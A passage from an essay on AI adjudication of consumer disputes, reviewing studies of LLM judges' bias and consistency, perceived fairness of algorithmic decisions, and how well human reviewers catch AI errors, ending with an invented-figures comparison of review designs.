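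Small changes in the way a question is presented can also change the answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examines models that grade other models' answers. At a common randomness setting, a model gave the same verdict on repeated trials about 86 per cent of the time. Changing the instructions also affected the verdicts, and some models favoured whichever answer came first. Repeating the question and taking the majority verdict reduces the random variation but not the preference for the first answer. These models weren't deciding legal disputes, but a similar preference in an ADR entity's software could favour the buyer just because the complaint comes before the reply.

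Tests on criminal cases point to a similar risk. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors tended to stick to their early impressions. Wills has tested whether the order of evidence affects GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, and notes that it can affect judges too.

Bias is harder to detect because it may not show in any single ruling. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tests whether rulings change when irrelevant details are added, such as the presiding judge's religion or savings. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares 26 models with people on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers generally followed people's, but were more favourable to the government and to corporations. This is worrying for consumer disputes, where one party is nearly always a company. However, the comparison does not show whether the people or the models were closer to the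 law.

Researchers have studied credibility much less. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* finds that a defendant's emotional statement can help or hurt him with simulated jurors, and notes that a transcript leaves out his face and body language. None of these studies tests whether a current model can tell an honest witness from a dishonest one. This gap matters most for disputes that would otherwise have a hearing, because a human arbitrator deciding on documents alone cannot see the witness either.

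Reliance on past decisions is partly a design choice. Quinn Emanuel describes the AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator as applying "historical decision-making and a standardized rulebook" to new facts. This helps when the old decisions were sound, but not when the new case differs in a way they do not cover. The strong effect of precedent on GPT-4o suggests that general-purpose models also tend to follow past decisions, but the experiment did not test whether a model would recognise that an old rule no longer fits.

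Parties may also write their submissions to influence the system. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how much arguments influence models used as legal decision tools.

### How consistent people are

These weaknesses do not show that people do better. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave three trained examiners and 26 models the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam to mark, along with the official marking rules and a reference answer. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the examiners scored 0.36 and three leading models scored 0.77.

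Grading an essay is like deciding a dispute in that both involve applying written rules to somebody's argument. If trained examiners with a reference answer disagree this much, adjudicators without one may well disagree about a broken drum. The buyer's refund would then depend partly on which adjudicator handled her case. This and the judges' inconsistent answers about the car accident are a fair argument for software, which could at least treat two buyers with the same evidence alike.

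The models agreed largely because their marks reflected the reading of the majority of examiners, which is not necessarily the correct one. Two examiners gave marks in one range and the third in another. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the first range, and only one came close to the third examiner's. If an ADR entity chose its software by testing agreement with a group of adjudicators, it would probably lose the minority view in the same way, and no party could hope to be assigned an adjudicator who held it.

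### Why a better average would not settle who should decide

Software can make fewer mistakes than human adjudicators and still leave some parties worse off, because its mistakes can fall on one group. Suppose that in 10,000 hypothetical disputes, a hundred adjudicators would get 1,000 wrong and software would get 500 wrong. The adjudicators have different habits, so their mistakes would affect many kinds of party. The software's mistakes could all affect buyers whose main evidence is a photograph, and every one of those buyers would lose. Adjudicators who trained together can share a blind spot too, but rarely as completely as copies of one program.

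The Kleros experiment shows how quickly such a pattern can appear. If a service used Claude to decide 50,000 complaints like Lemon's a year, moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would turn about 5,000 wins for customers into wins for the company, assuming the same proportion of rulings changed as in the experiment. Each new ruling might look reasonable on its own, so a customer would have no reason to suspect that the earlier version would have ruled in his favor.

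Supporters can reply that an error shared by thousands of cases is easier to correct, because a developer can fix one program in a day, whereas retraining a hundred adjudicators takes much longer. This helps only if someone compares outcomes across cases and versions of the program, and has a reason to correct errors that save the company money.

The Kleros team's remedy is a panel of several models, which could average out individual leanings as a tribunal of three arbitrators does. A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. ChatGPT and Claude differed on Lemon's customers, but the Thai study suggests that dozens of models can agree on a contested question. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* also found less variety among the models' answers than among people's. All 20 models on a panel could therefore make the same mistake, which would look more convincing than a mistake by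 one model.

Accuracy scores also depend on treating strict rule-following as a virtue. It usually is one for a filing deadline. But suppose a contract requires the buyer to report a defect "within a reasonable time", and she does so after three weeks because she was in hospital. A judge could accept that. Software that had turned "reasonable" into 14 days would reject her claim and those of everyone else in her position. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* reports that models occasionally make the mistake of treating a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

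Posner considers the models' formalism a possible weakness. Law students also tend to apply the law rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want students as judges. The judges may have responded to a sympathetic defendant because they wisely recognised when a rule produces an unjust result, or out of ordinary favouritism, which would help a charming trader as readily as a buyer in hospital. The experiment can't distinguish the two because it recorded only that sympathy changed the outcome.

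Legislators have to choose between a fixed deadline and a flexible one when they write the rule. If they want every late report rejected, they can specify 14 days, and software will probably apply that limit more reliably than people do. If they write "reasonable" instead, a model's higher score against a fixed answer does not show that it exercises better judgment. Posner wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case could go either way.

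## What parties lose if no person hears them

Even if software decided every dispute correctly, some losing parties would complain that nobody had listened to them. They might mean that they feel less fairly treated by a machine than by a person, which researchers can test. They might also mean that a machine treats them less fairly regardless of how they feel, and no survey can settle that.

How well a party feels treated can differ from how well she was treated. If an ADR entity told the buyer of the washing machine that an adjudicator had studied her letter when nobody had opened it, she might feel well treated although the entity had wronged her. Another buyer might feel cheated by an adjudicator who had spent a whole day on his file.

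### Why procedure affects acceptance

Since the 1970s, psychologists studying procedural justice have examined how people judge the way someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the decision itself. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews this research and adds two experiments. Litigants who believe a procedure was fair are more likely to accept the ruling and recognise the tribunal's authority. Respectful treatment and a decision-maker who seems neutral both contribute to that belief.

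People also rate a procedure as fairer if they can tell their side of the story, which researchers call voice. They value voice partly because it may change the result. But they value it even when it has little influence, because being allowed to speak acknowledges them as members of the community. Voice has this effect only if they feel heard and don't think the exercise is a sham. Giving reasons for the decision also helps, especially if they are specific, and losers ask for reasons more often than winners do.

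Most of this research concerned human decision-makers, so it left open whether the listener has to be a person. A hearing before software might feel like the sham that people resent, but people often treat computers as if they were social beings. For example, they rate a computer more favorably when they enter the rating on that same computer.

### John Smith before a human and an algorithm

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran their first experiment in September 2020 with 1,710 Americans, chosen to match the US population by age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one story about a man called John Smith, who lost in every version. In one version, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens and lost in arbitration. In the others, he was denied bail or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

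The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants.

| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Second experiment |
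|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow how the decision came about | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision each raised scores by about half the gap between human and algorithm. An algorithm that offered both scored about as well as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and point out that many human procedures have no hearing and produce decisions that are hard to understand.

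Adding a hearing can make up for an algorithm's lower fairness rating only if the human judges it is compared with don't hold one. Hearings raised the ratings of human judges at least as much as those of algorithms, so the judges still rated higher when both held hearings. The gap was 0.52 points without hearings and 0.65 with them, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A court that already holds hearings would therefore probably seem less fair if it replaced its judges with software. A service whose staff decide on documents alone might not seem less fair if it added a hearing when it replaced them with software.

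The camera case received the lowest ratings, whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Its human arbitrator was rated about 3.6 on average, compared with about 4.4 for an algorithm that sentenced John to prison. The researchers did not set out to test views of arbitration, and the stories differed in many ways, but the researchers suggest that people may trust public courts more than private arbitration. If so, an online dispute service would start with a reputation problem that hiring human arbitrators would not solve.

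Differences in the decision-maker's perceived accuracy explained about 29 per cent of the gap, and differences in the decision's perceived thoroughness explained 27 per cent. The belief that the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and voice for only 2 per cent. The bail story had described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate, but many participants evidently didn't believe it. If people mainly doubt the software's accuracy, the gap could shrink as its record improves.

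These percentages rest on the untestable assumption that no hidden trait shapes both a person's view of accuracy and their view of fairness. The participants were also judging someone else's case, and a buyer whose own letter went unanswered might care much more about voice than a stranger who reads about John. Both experiments predate ChatGPT, so few participants can have had a long conversation with a machine.

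Earlier findings were more mixed. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, covers experiments that found no difference in perceived fairness between humans and algorithms, and one in which people considered algorithms fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice. People tended to prefer humans for tasks that seemed to need intuition or subjective judgment.

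The result on understandable decisions also may not apply to language models. John's decision-maker followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor counted and what would have changed the outcome. People can't work that out from a language model's written reasons, but ordinary reasons seem to help too. In *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, Henning and Langenbach tested them with 4,250 participants in three scenarios of public decision-making. Reasons made decisions seem fairer whether a human or a machine had decided.

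### A brief human review satisfies most people

Most proposals for AI in dispute resolution keep a person somewhere in the process. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. They compared decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. They also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief, according to a seminar announcement of the same title (Hermstrüwer, 2026).

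Adding the human reviewer eliminated the gap overall, even when the review was brief. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because a judge's involvement reassures people only if they trust judges, though it is unclear from the published summaries whether the researchers tested this explanation.

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 264 participants. Participants rated AI judges as less fair in both procedure and treatment of the parties, but rated decisions made by a human and an AI together much like human ones. A sample of that size could miss a modest difference, so the larger study is stronger evidence.

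Few researchers have asked people who face such decisions for their views. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes and might therefore be flagged by software that looks for illegal rentals. They then gave 223 survey participants a scenario in which a city used such software, either alone or together with an official. Participants considered the combination more capable and more benevolent than software alone.

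Yurrita and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that found no significant benefit from human involvement. In one, a person supervised every automated decision, and in the other, only those where the system's confidence was low. A third study, in which a person evaluated the system's advice before deciding, did find a benefit, at least for simple tasks. Perhaps people want a person to make the decision, not just supervise the system. Review on request looks more like supervision, so the good results for human reviewers who decide every case may not extend to it.

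Evidence from real disputes is scarcer still. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice*, a review published in July 2026, found no study of how AI affected people whose cases it had sorted, advised on or decided in the UK justice system. Evaluators had instead asked the people who operate the tools.

Chen and colleagues conclude from their 2026 results that if people are as content with a glance as with a thorough review, an institution can make a bad automated process look legitimate by adding a token human. They call this "human-washing". A high satisfaction score would then also be almost no evidence that an ADR entity's reviewers read the files.

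### What a party may be owed whatever she feels

The second claim needs an argument about what a hearing is for. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of procedural justice to work out what explanation litigants should get when courts use opaque AI. Under a utilitarian theory, a hearing is valuable for its effects, such as preventing errors or making people more willing to comply, so software with equally good effects would be enough. Under a rights-based theory, litigants are owed certain treatment even if it improves nothing else. A relational theory concerns how judge and litigant deal with each other. The case for a human listener depends mostly on the rights-based and relational theories.

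Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia discuss two legal philosophers, Lon Fuller and Jeremy Waldron. Fuller thought adjudication is distinctive because the affected person takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour. Anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys the integrity of the process. Waldron adds that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Because an argument is addressed to somebody, on this view a party has not really taken part if no person receives it.

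Part of the worry is that software cannot understand a plea. In 2022, Chen and colleagues cited experiments in which a few ungrammatical distractors cut some reading systems' accuracy from over 75 per cent to 7 per cent. Current models cope far better with ordinary text, and whether a system that responds suitably to a plea also understands it is now mainly a philosophical question. The answer hardly matters to the café owner, who needs someone to apply a two-year warranty, but it matters more to the buyer who reported a defect late because she was in hospital, since she is asking for an exception from someone who knows what being ill is like.

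A party may also want a decision-maker whom her plea can move. Being moved can simply mean being open to a new reason, which need not involve favouritism. Software can meet that standard to some extent, because its output changes with the arguments it receives. But it cannot be reluctant to rule against her, and reluctance often makes a conscientious adjudicator read the file again.

The argument from responsibility seems the strongest of the three. An adjudicator who rules against the buyer has formed a view about her conduct, and can be at fault for forming it carelessly. If software makes the same finding, the ADR entity can pay compensation for a mistake, but nobody there believed that she overloaded the machine, so nobody can explain or apologise for that belief. This argument is separate from the legal right to an independent tribunal. A company that knowingly chose an AI decision-maker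 has probably given up any claim to such an explanation or apology.

People can be careless and biased too, and defenders of AI often reply that the choice is between two imperfect decision-makers. Lopes (2025) argues that human and AI decision-making are not equally problematic on bias, and that AI can make a procedure seem less fair in ways that human judging does not.

### Paper files and long queues

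A fairer comparison is with the procedures people actually get, many of which use only documents. The adjudicator never sees the buyer, and the buyer never learns which parts of her letter the adjudicator found hard to believe. If a hearing means being able to watch the decision-maker listen and to answer their doubts, she doesn't get one in these cases, even though a human decides.

This reply is effective against the claim about voice but less so against the claim about responsibility. A person who decides the case from documents may still be struck by one sentence in the buyer's letter, and she will have to put her name to the decision. How much this matters depends on whether she has time to read the letter.

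Long delays also leave parties unheard. At the pace of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a buyer who needs a washing machine will have bought another one long before anyone decides her claim. Some people will drop their claim or never file it, so nobody hears them at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI judges could let more people get a decision in a public forum, which might increase procedural justice overall even if each decision seemed slightly less fair. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) similarly allows that AI could handle repetitive small claims through digital forms, with an appeal to a human judge as a safeguard.

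The argument from delay supports faster procedures, and AI is only one way to get them. A tribunal could also hire more adjudicators, if the government will pay for them.

### One losing buyer under three procedures

Suppose the ADR entity finds that the buyer overloaded the washing machine and awards her nothing. The outcome and evidence are the same in all three procedures below, and none includes an oral hearing.

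| What the buyer receives | A person decides | A person signs an AI draft | AI decides, with review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to her letter before the outcome | From the adjudicator | From the reviewer, if she opens the file | From no person |
| Reasons | The adjudicator's own | The software's, which the reviewer adopts | The software's |
| Somebody who answers for the finding | The adjudicator | The reviewer | The entity, and a reviewer if the buyer asks |
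| Likely sense of fairness | The standard for comparison | About the same for most people | Lower, at least before a review |

If a person decides against the buyer, the decision comes from someone who could have believed her. She may dislike it, but she knows whom to be angry with. She may also have waited most of a year for it, and she has to trust that the adjudicator read her letter carefully.

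If a person signs an AI draft, the buyer probably gets an answer sooner, and it looks the same as before, with a name at the bottom. The 2026 experiments suggest that she will feel about as fairly treated as before. If the reviewer read her letter and considered whether the draft dealt with it, she has received a human answer, even if software chose the words, but if the reviewer read only the draft, the only human contribution is the signature. The buyer cannot tell which happened, so her sense of being treated fairly is a less reliable guide to whether she was than it is under the other procedures.

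If AI decides, she may get the outcome within days, with a notice that she can ask for a person to review it. She is likely to rate the procedure lower because no person has considered her letter yet. But if she asks for a review, she can tell a person exactly what the decision got wrong, which a documents-only procedure rarely lets a losing party do. If the reviewer considers her objection and replies to it, she could get more of a hearing than the buyer whose case went to a human adjudicator from the start.

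If a buyer understood the notice offering her a hearing and didn't ask for one, sheturned it down, as litigants have always been free to do. But a buyer who didn't understand the offer has lost her case without anyone hearing it and without choosing to give up a hearing.

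## Whether human review corrects errors, and what it needs to do so

A human review can make a losing buyer feel heard, but it changes her result only if the reviewer notices what the software got wrong. Legislators and arbitral institutions mostly assume reviewers will. Researchers have tested this assumption with laypeople, law students and judges. Reviewers did fairly well when they could check the AI's answer against a document, and much worse when they had to weigh testimony and the AI had given them a wrong answer.

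### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the fullest case against the assumption that human review corrects errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, and others stress that officials may depart from its advice. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term.

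Green argues that people are bad at reviewing AI decisions. One reason is automation bias, which can lead a reviewer to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or to follow the system's advice even though the file contradicts it. People also reject good advice. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations did not reliably help, and in some studies they made people trust wrong advice more.

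If Green is right, requiring human oversight can itself do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. In his main example, *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Green argues that if the court would not allow the score without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with that oversight. Oversight rules also shift blame for a system's failures onto the official who approved the result, and away from the managers who chose the system and the vendor that designed it.

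Green, who does not want software to decide alone, would require a public body to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. An ADR entity that followed this advice would test its reviewers on drafts with known mistakes before promising human review.

A later finding that even a brief human review satisfies most people supports his point about legitimacy. But that point depends on his claim about reviewers' ability, because if reviewers catch most errors, requiring them does more than make decisions look legitimate. Much of his evidence concerns risk scores and predictions, and all of it predates today's language models.

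### Forming a view before or after seeing the AI's answer

One possible remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 Spanish participants. Each judged three criminal cases from written witness statements, with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had invented the system's assessments, one of which contradicted the witnesses.

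One group gave its own judgment and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. The other group did these two steps in reverse order. The table shows how many people were right in the case where the AI's assessment was wrong.

| Step | Own judgment first | AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Giving their own judgment | 66% | 37% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

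People who had not yet seen the wrong assessment did much better. Once they saw it, they lost most of that advantage, and the remaining gap between 43 and 34 per cent could easily be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment, and 58 corrected it. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining answer on a three-point scale of guilt, although the witnesses' testimony clearly supported a different answer. A reviewer of civil claims might compromise in the same way. If she would have awarded the buyer 400 euros but reads a draft that awards nothing, she may award 200 and believe she has corrected the draft.

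A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine cases with clearer evidence. The AI's assessment was wrong in three of them. With the wrong assessments on the screen, about 30 per cent of each group got all three cases right, regardless of which step came first.

An earlier experiment, cited by Agudo and colleagues, gives more support for having reviewers record their own answer before they see the algorithm's. People estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and those who recorded an estimate first were the most accurate. Recording a first answer is therefore worth trying, for instance with the AI Arbitrator, but it will not reliably stop reviewers from changing that answer once they see the AI's. The record also lets a supervisor see when a reviewer abandoned her own view and ask why, a check that does not depend on the reviewer's willpower.

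The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, but professionals also miss errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to correct deliberately wrong scores on student work. When a score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22 per cent further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as coming from AI instead of a person. When a score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. If reviewers of disputes behave similarly, the label "AI" would lead them to correct a decision less accurately when it is too harsh on a buyer, but would have no clear effect when it is too generous.

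### Risk scores in front of judges

Experiments with sitting judges are rare, and the best known concern bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai 2024) reports a randomised trial of a score that estimates the risk of releasing an arrested person before trial. The judge made the decision in every case, but received the score's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. The recommendations did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate.

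*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of preliminary data, found that giving a judge an algorithmic score had little overall impact on the judge's decisions. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) similarly concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This does not look like automation bias. A judge who barely uses a score will repeat few of its mistakes but will also gain little from it.

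Officials in Catalonia seem to behave very differently. They confirm or change ratings from RisCanvi, a system that assesses the risk that prisoners will reoffend. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, the officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time. The two settings differ in many ways, so nobody can attribute the contrast to one cause. But the bail judge had to make a decision and could treat the score as one piece of information, whereas the Catalan officials start from a finished answer. An arbitrator who receives a complete draft award is in the same position as the officials.

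### Debt cases in Los Angeles

The test that most resembles reviewing a small civil claim comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Its staff review as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases, which the creditor can win because the defendant has not responded. Defendants respond in only 6 per cent of the court's debt collection cases, so staff usually have to find errors without the defendant's help. They have about four minutes to check each file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen requirements.

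Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 of these cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 per cent, a major defect should have prevented judgment altogether, for example because the creditor had sued too late. Separately, 10 per cent contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum. In a random sample of 92 requests, also part of the audit, six had defects serious enough for refusal, but the court refused none on the grounds the researchers examined. Human review can therefore fail almost completely even when no AI is involved.

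The researchers then built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the line or table in the file that supports the answer. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 cases, spending at most ten minutes on each case. They chose at random which students received the assistant.

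| Result | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cases with a defect that should prevent judgment | 73% | 82% |
| Noticed inconsistencies that should reduce the sum | 61% | 94% |
| Accepted cases without a defect that should prevent judgment | 82% | 91% |

The first row is based on only 11 defective cases and the second on 18, so the exact percentages mean little. Across all the requirements, students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on a few they followed a wrong recommendation where students without the assistant had got the answer right.

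This is good evidence against the broadest version of Green's claim. The students could check a recommendation in seconds by reading the highlighted line, and Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI helps most where checking an answer is quicker than finding it. The assistant helped less with tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, and both groups missed half of the six defects of that kind.

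In some respects, the experiment made human review easier than it is in court. The students had a checklist and more than twice the court's time, and they had reviewed only a dozen cases, whereas court staff review hundreds. Even without AI, the students refused nearly three-quarters of the seriously defective cases, while the court had refused none of its six. The extra time and the checklist may matter as much as the software, although nobody tested them separately.

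### Judges who draft with AI

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in Pakistan, which gave judges AI for their own research and writing. It randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani law, and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course and did not receive JudgeGPT.

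In a district with the median share of judges from the first group, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3 per cent above the average. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, which is reassuring about speed but provides little evidence about errors. An appeal shows that a losing party objected and could afford to appeal, and it will take years to see how many of the decisions higher courts reverse.

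The training led judges to rely on JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where a false answer is harder to detect. They therefore avoided some errors that they would have struggled to catch.

A shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix shows what can happen when nobody checks AI-assisted work. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on the case, breaking a chambers rule that he had given staff only verbally. The court issued an early draft of the opinion on 30 June 2025, before the usual levels of review, and the defendants' lawyers reported errors three weeks later. Grassley (2025), the senator who asked for the explanation, lists quotations that the defendants denied making, quotations that don't appear in the cited cases, and cases whose outcomes the opinion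 misstated.

Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, gave a similar account of a restraining order from 20 July. A clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and the draft went onto the court's docket without the normal review. According to MeriTalk, a technology news site, the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and relied on declarations by four people who had no connection to the case. Wingate replaced the order three days later and blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

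The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges had signed the rulings. Both chambers had several levels of review, but the errors got through because these were skipped. The parties' lawyers found the errors because they could read the reasons and look up the sources. A buyer without a lawyer would probably not have noticed the errors.

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and has staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. The federal courts had issued interim guidance on 31 July, which advised verifying all AI output independently and not delegating core judicial functions, according to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). Wingate's procedure is stronger than advice alone because a missing printout is visible before the judge signs. It is best at catching invented cases, like those in the ARIHQ award, and would be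 less effective at catching a clerk's misreading of the evidence.

### How far the findings carry over to civil disputes

Bail decisions depend on predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody can look that up, and if he stays in jail, nobody learns what he would have done. Most civil disputes concern something that has already happened, and the file may contain the answer. The café owner's contract gives her a two-year warranty. If the draft says six months, the reviewer only has to check the contract to find the error, so the Los Angeles results should apply quite well to disputes like hers.

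The washing-machine claim is different because no page states why the drum seized. The reviewer has to weigh the trader's account against the buyer's, much as participants in the Spanish experiments weighed witness statements. A wrong draft could sway the reviewer more than the AI swayed those participants, because the draft gives two pages of reasons and their AI gave only a rating. It could also sway the reviewer less if those reasons lead the reviewer to a photograph that does not show what the draft claims.

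In contested cases, the reviewer may also have the losing party's objection to guide her. The Los Angeles reviewers rarely had such objections, and the bail experiments did not test their effect.

None of these experiments gave professionals complete AI drafts in contested civil cases and counted how many errors the professionals corrected, so any correction rate quoted for an arbitrator reviewing an AI award is a guess. The bail studies give the least guidance because they measured whether a score improved decisions and did not count corrections to a draft.

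### What a reviewer needs

A right to review helps the buyer only if she can use it and the reviewer can find and correct the mistake. The conditions below follow from that. Research supports some of them, while others rest on fairness or simple logic.

| Condition | What it means for the buyer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She knows that software shaped the outcome and how to object | Principle |
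| Reasons | She and the reviewer can see which evidence and rule decided the claim | Good evidence if the reasons link to the file |
| Full file | The reviewer can open every document, including those the draft ignores | Some evidence |
| Time | The reviewer can read the disputed documents before deciding | Suggestive evidence |
| Competence | The reviewer knows the law and the system's usual mistakes | Mixed evidence |
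| Power to change the result | The reviewer can award 400 euros without a manager's permission | Logic |
| Independence from whoever gains by speed | Nobody pays or ranks the reviewer by the number of drafts she approves | Principle, untested here |
| No effect before the review ends | Nobody has to pay or loses a right while the reviewer is still reading | Principle |
| Published rates of change | Outsiders can see how often reviews alter outcomes | Principle |

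An AI's reasons need to be presented with care, because fluent ones can make human review worse. The assistant in Los Angeles showed students the sentence it relied on, so they did not have to take its explanation on trust. A draft that cites the technician's report on page four gives the reviewer much more to test than one that only includes the claim "the evidence suggests overloading".

Even precise citations direct the reviewer's attention to what the system found and away from what it missed, so she also needs the full file. If the draft omits the buyer's repair receipt on page 30, every citation in it can be accurate and the result still wrong. The reviewer should therefore see the buyer's objection and the list of documents before she reads the draft.

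Training is not always enough to make reviewers competent. It changed how Pakistani judges used AI, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system. Telling reviewers how often the system errs, and in which kinds of case, would at least give them a reason to check its output. The Catalan officials probably don't know that only 18 per cent of the prisoners RisCanvi rates as high-risk go on to reoffend, because the system does not display the figure.

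Reviewers need the power to change the result, but that power alone does not ensure that they correct errors. Judges in bail cases have always had it, and Green's examples show some of them using it badly.

Institutions are most likely to neglect the condition that reviewers be independent of anyone who gains from speed. An ADR entity can comply with every rule about conflicts of interest between buyer and trader while paying its reviewers a fixed sum per case, so that they earn less per hour when they spend longer on a file. These studies did not test how payment affects the correction of AI errors, but legislators can see the incentive to rush without an experiment.

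Suspending the outcome during the review is also a matter of principle. Wingate's faulty order stood for three days. If it had frozen a household's bank account and caused the household to miss its rent, correcting the order on the third day would not have undone that harm.

### Reviewing every draft or only the cases where someone asks

Meeting these conditions takes time, which again raises the choice between reviewing every case and reviewing only on request. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose bringing in human experts through appeals against algorithmic decisions. An example with invented figures shows what the choice depends on.

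Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. In one design, a person spends 30 minutes reviewing each draft, which takes 5,000 hours in total. The reviews correct 60 per cent of the wrong results but make 1 per cent of the right ones wrong. That leaves 200 of the original errors and adds 95 new ones, for a total of 295.

In the other design, a person reviews a case only if a party asks. Suppose 20 per cent of wronged parties ask, along with 3 per cent of parties in the correctly decided cases. That makes 100 justified requests and 285 others. Suppose also that the reviewer, with two hours for each file and an objection to guide her, corrects 80 per cent of the errors she sees and again wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct decisions she reviews. The review takes 770 hours and leaves about 423 errors.

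| Design (invented figures) | Errors left | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 |
| Every draft, 60% of errors corrected | 295 | 5,000 |
| Every draft, 20% of errors corrected | 495 | 5,000 |
| On request, 20% of wronged parties ask | 423 | 770 |
| On request, 52% of wronged parties ask | 295 | 1,090 |

With these figures, reviewing every draft removes more errors than review on request only if reviewers correct more than about 34 per cent of the errors. If they correct only 20 per cent, 5,000 hours of work remove a net five errors, and review on request removes more in less than a sixth of the hours.

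Review on request would leave as few errors as the better full review, 295, only if about 52 per cent of wronged parties asked for it. There are no data yet on request rates under the EU's new right, and experience with similar remedies gives little reason to expect that half would ask. If only a fifth ask, 423 errors remain, and 400 of them affect people who never asked. An entity that chose this design could use part of the 4,230 hours it saves to explain outcomes to losing parties and help them object.

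In the example, requests direct reviewers to cases that are more likely to be wrong. About one requested case in four contains an error, compared with one in twenty overall. If the entity used all 5,000 hours to review a random quarter of the files for two hours each, with the same 80 per cent success rate, about 424 errors would remain. Review on request leaves almost the same number after only 770 hours. The comparison slightly favours random review, because a reviewer without an objection to guide her would probably catch fewer errors.

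Because right results far outnumber wrong ones, review can do net harm even if it spoils only a small share of the right results. If reviewers of every draft corrected 60 per cent of the errors but spoiled slightly more than 3 per cent of the right results, they would introduce more errors than they removed. The figure of 1 per cent for spoiled results may be optimistic. Even with the assistant, the Los Angeles students refused 9 per cent of the cases that had no defect serious enough to prevent judgment, some of them presumably because the assistant had wrongly flagged a defect.

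### Why a low rate of change proves little

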